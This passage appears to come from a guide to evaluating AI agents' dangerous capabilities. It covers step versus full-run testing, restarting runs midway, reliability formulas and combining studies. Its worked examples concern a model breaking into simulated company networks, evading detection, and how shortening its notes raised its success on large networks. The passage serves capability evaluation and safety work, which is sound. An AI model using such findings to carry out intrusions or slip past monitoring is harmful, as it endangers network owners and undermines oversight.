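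It is easy to mismatch the budgets for the step tests and the full run. If each of five steps gets 20 million tokens and the full run also gets 20 million, the full run has only a fifth of the steps' combined budget. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, recommend making the comparison twice where possible, once with equal budgets for each step and once with equal totals.

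### Starting some runs midway

A low completion rate may reflect only the number of steps. In an example from Peng and colleagues, an agent that succeeds at each of four independent software repairs 80% of the time should complete all four 41% of the time. If it completes them only 10% of the time, something about the full run is probably making the repairs harder.

To find where this happens, testers can compare each step's isolated rate q with its conditional rate r:

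ln(P_expected / P_observed) = ln(q₁/r₁) + ln(q₂/r₂) + … + ln(qₙ/rₙ)

P_expected is the product of the isolated rates, and P_observed is the completion rate in full runs. Peng and colleagues call the total the horizon residual. In the repair example it is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41, which corresponds to a fourfold shortfall. The largest term on the right marks the step where most of the shortfall appears, but an earlier step may have caused it.

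Starting the model at the same step under different conditions can help identify the cause of a failure. The coding benchmark *ChainSWE* (2026) has three modes. In the first, an agent starts each bug in software in which every earlier bug has been correctly fixed. In the second, it inherits its own earlier repairs but begins a new conversation. In the third, it also keeps the record of its earlier work. Peng and colleagues report that agents fixed 58.9% of bugs from the correct starting point and 36.5% when they inherited their own changes. Nearly half of the later failures (318 of 663) were on bugs that the same systems could fix from the correct starting point.

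For a network intrusion, testers could start the model from a position they prepared, from one it reached itself but with tidy notes, and from that same position with its original notes. If performance dropped from the first test to the second, that would suggest the model's earlier actions had left the network in a worse state. A drop from the second to the third would suggest that its notes were the problem.

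Starting an agent midway through a task can also reveal part of the plan, so Peng and colleagues recommend one version that states the goal of the step and another that states only the final goal. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, adds that designers should check whether agents reach the positions being compared. If every model leaves the intended route before a step, testing that step tells designers little about the models' full runs.

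Midway starts also help compare models. For example, an old model might reach the main server on 10 of 100 networks, all of them easy, and take control of nine. A new model might reach it on 60 and take control of 42. If we count only the networks where each model reached the server, the old model looks better, at 90% against 70%, even though the new one took control of nearly five times as many.

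Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, avoid this problem by having two models continue from copies of the same positions. They compared two versions of a model on simulated household tasks, one trained on examples and the other also trained by trial and error. The second version got to within two actions of success about six times as often. It was also better at finishing from the same position, so both abilities had improved.

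### Holding out workflows and deciding when to stop adding tasks

Before relying on step scores, evaluators can test whether they predict the results of full runs. With eight simulated networks, for example, they could use five to develop a prediction method, write down the expected completion rates for the other three, and only then do the full runs on those three. Holding out a few attempts on each network instead would be too easy a test, because the method would already reflect that network's peculiarities.

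If the predictions are accurate, step scores can reasonably replace full runs after a minor model update. However, three correct predictions are a short record, and a major new model may behave differently. If completion rates are higher than predicted, the evaluators should look for retries or routes they missed. If the rates are lower, starting runs partway through can help find the reason.

More tasks do not always make the results more reliable. A simplified version of Hardy and colleagues' formula for the reliability R of a model ranking is:

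R = M / (M + T/n + S/a + E/(n × a))

M is the variation from lasting differences between models. T measures how much the models' relative performance depends on the task, S measures how much it depends on the supporting software, and E is the remaining variation. The test uses n tasks, and a is the number of kinds of supporting software. Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain n but doesn't change S/a.

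In Hardy and colleagues' main data, each benchmark used only two or three kinds of software. Even adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by less than 0.10. For ranking models across different kinds of work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

Cost matters too, because a new workflow is much more expensive than another task cut from an existing one. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* gives a formula for how many patients to put in each therapy group, which evaluators could adapt to choose the number of tasks m per workflow:

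m = √((c/s) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

Here c is the cost of building another workflow, s is the cost of adding one task, and ρ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same workflow. If a workflow costs $50,000 and a task costs $500, the best number of tasks per workflow is 20 when ρ is 0.2, 10 when it is 0.5 and 5 when it is 0.8. Beyond that number, a new workflow gives more precision for the money. These numbers apply to estimating an average across workflows. A team that wants to know which step stops a model may need more tasks from one workflow.

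### Reynolds's audit

Evaluators often have to combine results from studies that nobody planned together. In July 2026, Reynolds published a procedure for checking whether such results can be combined and illustrated it with a legal example.

In the example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when testers supply the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from an AI research tool. If the tool also overlooks a decisive case in 20% of requests, one memo in five would be defective even though both results were correct. The first study couldn't detect these omissions because testers supplied the texts, and the second counted only invented citations. A reader who multiplied the 10% of wrong answers by the 1% of invented citations that lawyers miss would expect only one bad memo in 1,000.

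The audit compares the end point of one study with the starting point of the next in five respects. The table applies the audit to two results for GPT-6 Astra. Astra solved Zero Energy in all 11 runs that finished, and it scored 52% on Irregular's tasks about avoiding detection. Together, these results do not show that Astra could take over a defended network unnoticed about half the time.

| What to compare | AISI's Zero Energy runs | Irregular's detection tasks | Do they match? |
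|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Astra with AISI's supporting software | Astra with Irregular's supporting software | Only partly |
| Population | One simulated company | Part of a set of 22 separate challenges | No |
| Conditions | Automated defenses and no security team | Existing security and monitoring tools | Unclear |
| Outcome | Completing the attack | Completing a task without detection | No |
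| Period | 2026 | 2026 | Yes, if the model version was the same |

Where the two differ, an evaluator needs evidence that connects them. Here, the obvious test is to rerun Zero Energy with a security team watching.

Even when all five match, combining the two studies can give a wrong result. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of errors on average, but the best AI systems mostly make the kind of error that reviewers miss. Applying the average to those systems would make them look safer than they are. Evaluators also have to include the uncertainty of both studies in the combined result and check whether the studies shared data, which would make them less independent.

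Reynolds calls it replacement when one study makes another unnecessary. If a company has let a model attack a faithful copy of its network, it has little need for a puzzle score to judge whether that network is vulnerable, but the attack doesn't show that the puzzles were a good test.

Reynolds labels each claim supported, defeated or unresolved under a rule that the evaluator sets in advance. In a constructed example, a law firm checks 200 final memos to test the claim that at most 3% are defective. With one defective memo, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 2.35%, so the claim is supported. With two, the upper limit is 3.11%, so the claim is unresolved. With 18, the lower limit is 5.9%, which is above 3%, so the claim is defeated. Because one memo can change the label, a firm that set its tolerance after seeing the results could easily pick one that gave the label it wanted.

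The procedure can't prevent every abuse. Reynolds acknowledges that an evaluator can keep narrowing a failed claim until it passes, and proposes studying whether audits lead to better decisions.

### Irregular's capability levels

While Reynolds keeps results separate unless evidence connects them, Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* reduces many results to one number. Testers set a threshold in advance, such as a 10% success rate, group tasks by difficulty, and calculate the model's success rate for each group. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate crosses the threshold. Analysts then list the combinations of capabilities that would make an attack possible, and treat the model as a risk if it meets any of them.

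A single number is convenient for decision-makers, and a low threshold is sensible when attackers can retry. Irregular accepts that the method loses information, and its results for challenges on real software and hardware show how much it loses.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

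With a 10% threshold, both models would be at the Hard level, although Astra solved 2.5 times as many challenges as Sol. The method also relies on success falling as difficulty rises, but Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, so the predicted difficulty was evidently a poor guide to Sol's performance.

Combining capability levels also means using scores for separate skills to make a claim about a whole attack. In Irregular's first tests, Sol solved all 22 separate challenges at least once but succeeded in only 28% of its attempts at multi-stage scenarios. Capability levels are therefore more useful for deciding when to start full runs than for replacing them.

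### One model, three write-ups

Suppose testers build three small and three large simulated company networks and divide each intrusion into five steps. They first test a model on each step from a prepared position. Then they give it ten full attempts on each network, with the same tools and total budget.

| Step | Success from a prepared start | Success in full runs |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 95% | 57 of 60 (95%) |
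| Steal a password | 90% | 51 of 57 (89%) |
| Reach other machines | 90% | 25 of 51 (49%) |
| Take over the main server | 80% | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Copy the data | 95% | 18 of 19 (95%) |

Multiplying the rates from prepared starts gives a predicted completion rate of 58%. The model completed 18 of 60 runs, or 30%. All 18 were on the small networks, where its completion rate was 60%, close to the prediction. On the large networks it never got past the third step.

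The testers then restart the third step from the 51 positions the model reached by itself, but replace its long notes with a short summary. The model now passes 43 times instead of 25.

An evaluator who has only the results from prepared starts could write:

> The model passed each of five steps of an intrusion in 80% to 95% of attempts when testers prepared its starting position. The tests did not include a complete intrusion, and the results do not rule one out, because no step reliably stopped the model.

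With only the completion counts from full runs, the conclusion would be:

> The model took over small simulated networks without help in 18 of 30 attempts. It failed in all 30 attempts on large networks, and the tests do not show why. No human defenders took part.

With both sets of results and the restarts, the evaluator can say more:

> The model took over small simulated networks without help in 18 of 30 attempts. On large networks, its own long notes were probably the main obstacle, because when testers replaced them with a summary, it usually passed the step where it had failed. An attacker could make the same change, so the model's failures on large networks are weak evidence of safety. No human defenders took part in the tests.

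The next table marks which other sentences each set of results would justify.

| Sentence | Prepared starts only | Full runs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model can do each step from a prepared start." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The model can take over a small simulated network." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Shorter notes would probably help it on large networks." | No | No | Yes |
| "The model completes 58% of intrusions." | No | No | No |
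| "The model could take over most small companies." | No | No | No |
| "The model could replace a penetration tester." | No | No | No |

The evaluator could also estimate how shorter notes would change the completion rate. If the last two steps went as well on large networks as on small ones, the overall rate would rise from 30% to about 52%. This is only a prediction, so the testers should run the full intrusion with shorter notes before they report it as a result.

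### Warning signs for readers

- **An average without completions.** The report should also say how many runs finished.
- **A success rate without a margin of error.** The experiments in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) repeated each configuration five times, and the margins were still wide.
- **"Solved at least once" without the number of attempts.** The model may have needed two attempts or 200.
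- **A failure without a budget.** The report should give the token limit, the tools and the effort spent on elicitation.
- **A completion rate that nobody observed.** If the figure comes from multiplying step scores, the report should say so and give the Fréchet bounds.
- **Missing runs.** The report should explain why the testers left them out.
- **A comparison between different tests.** A new model's higher score may come from an easier test set, better software or a larger budget.
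- **Two models tied near 100%.** The test may be too easy to show which one is more dangerous.
- **A summary that is broader than the results.** "Took over a simulated network" sometimes becomes "can hack companies" by the first page.
- **A role claimed from tasks.** If people chose every assignment and decided when the work was good enough, the test did not cover the whole job.
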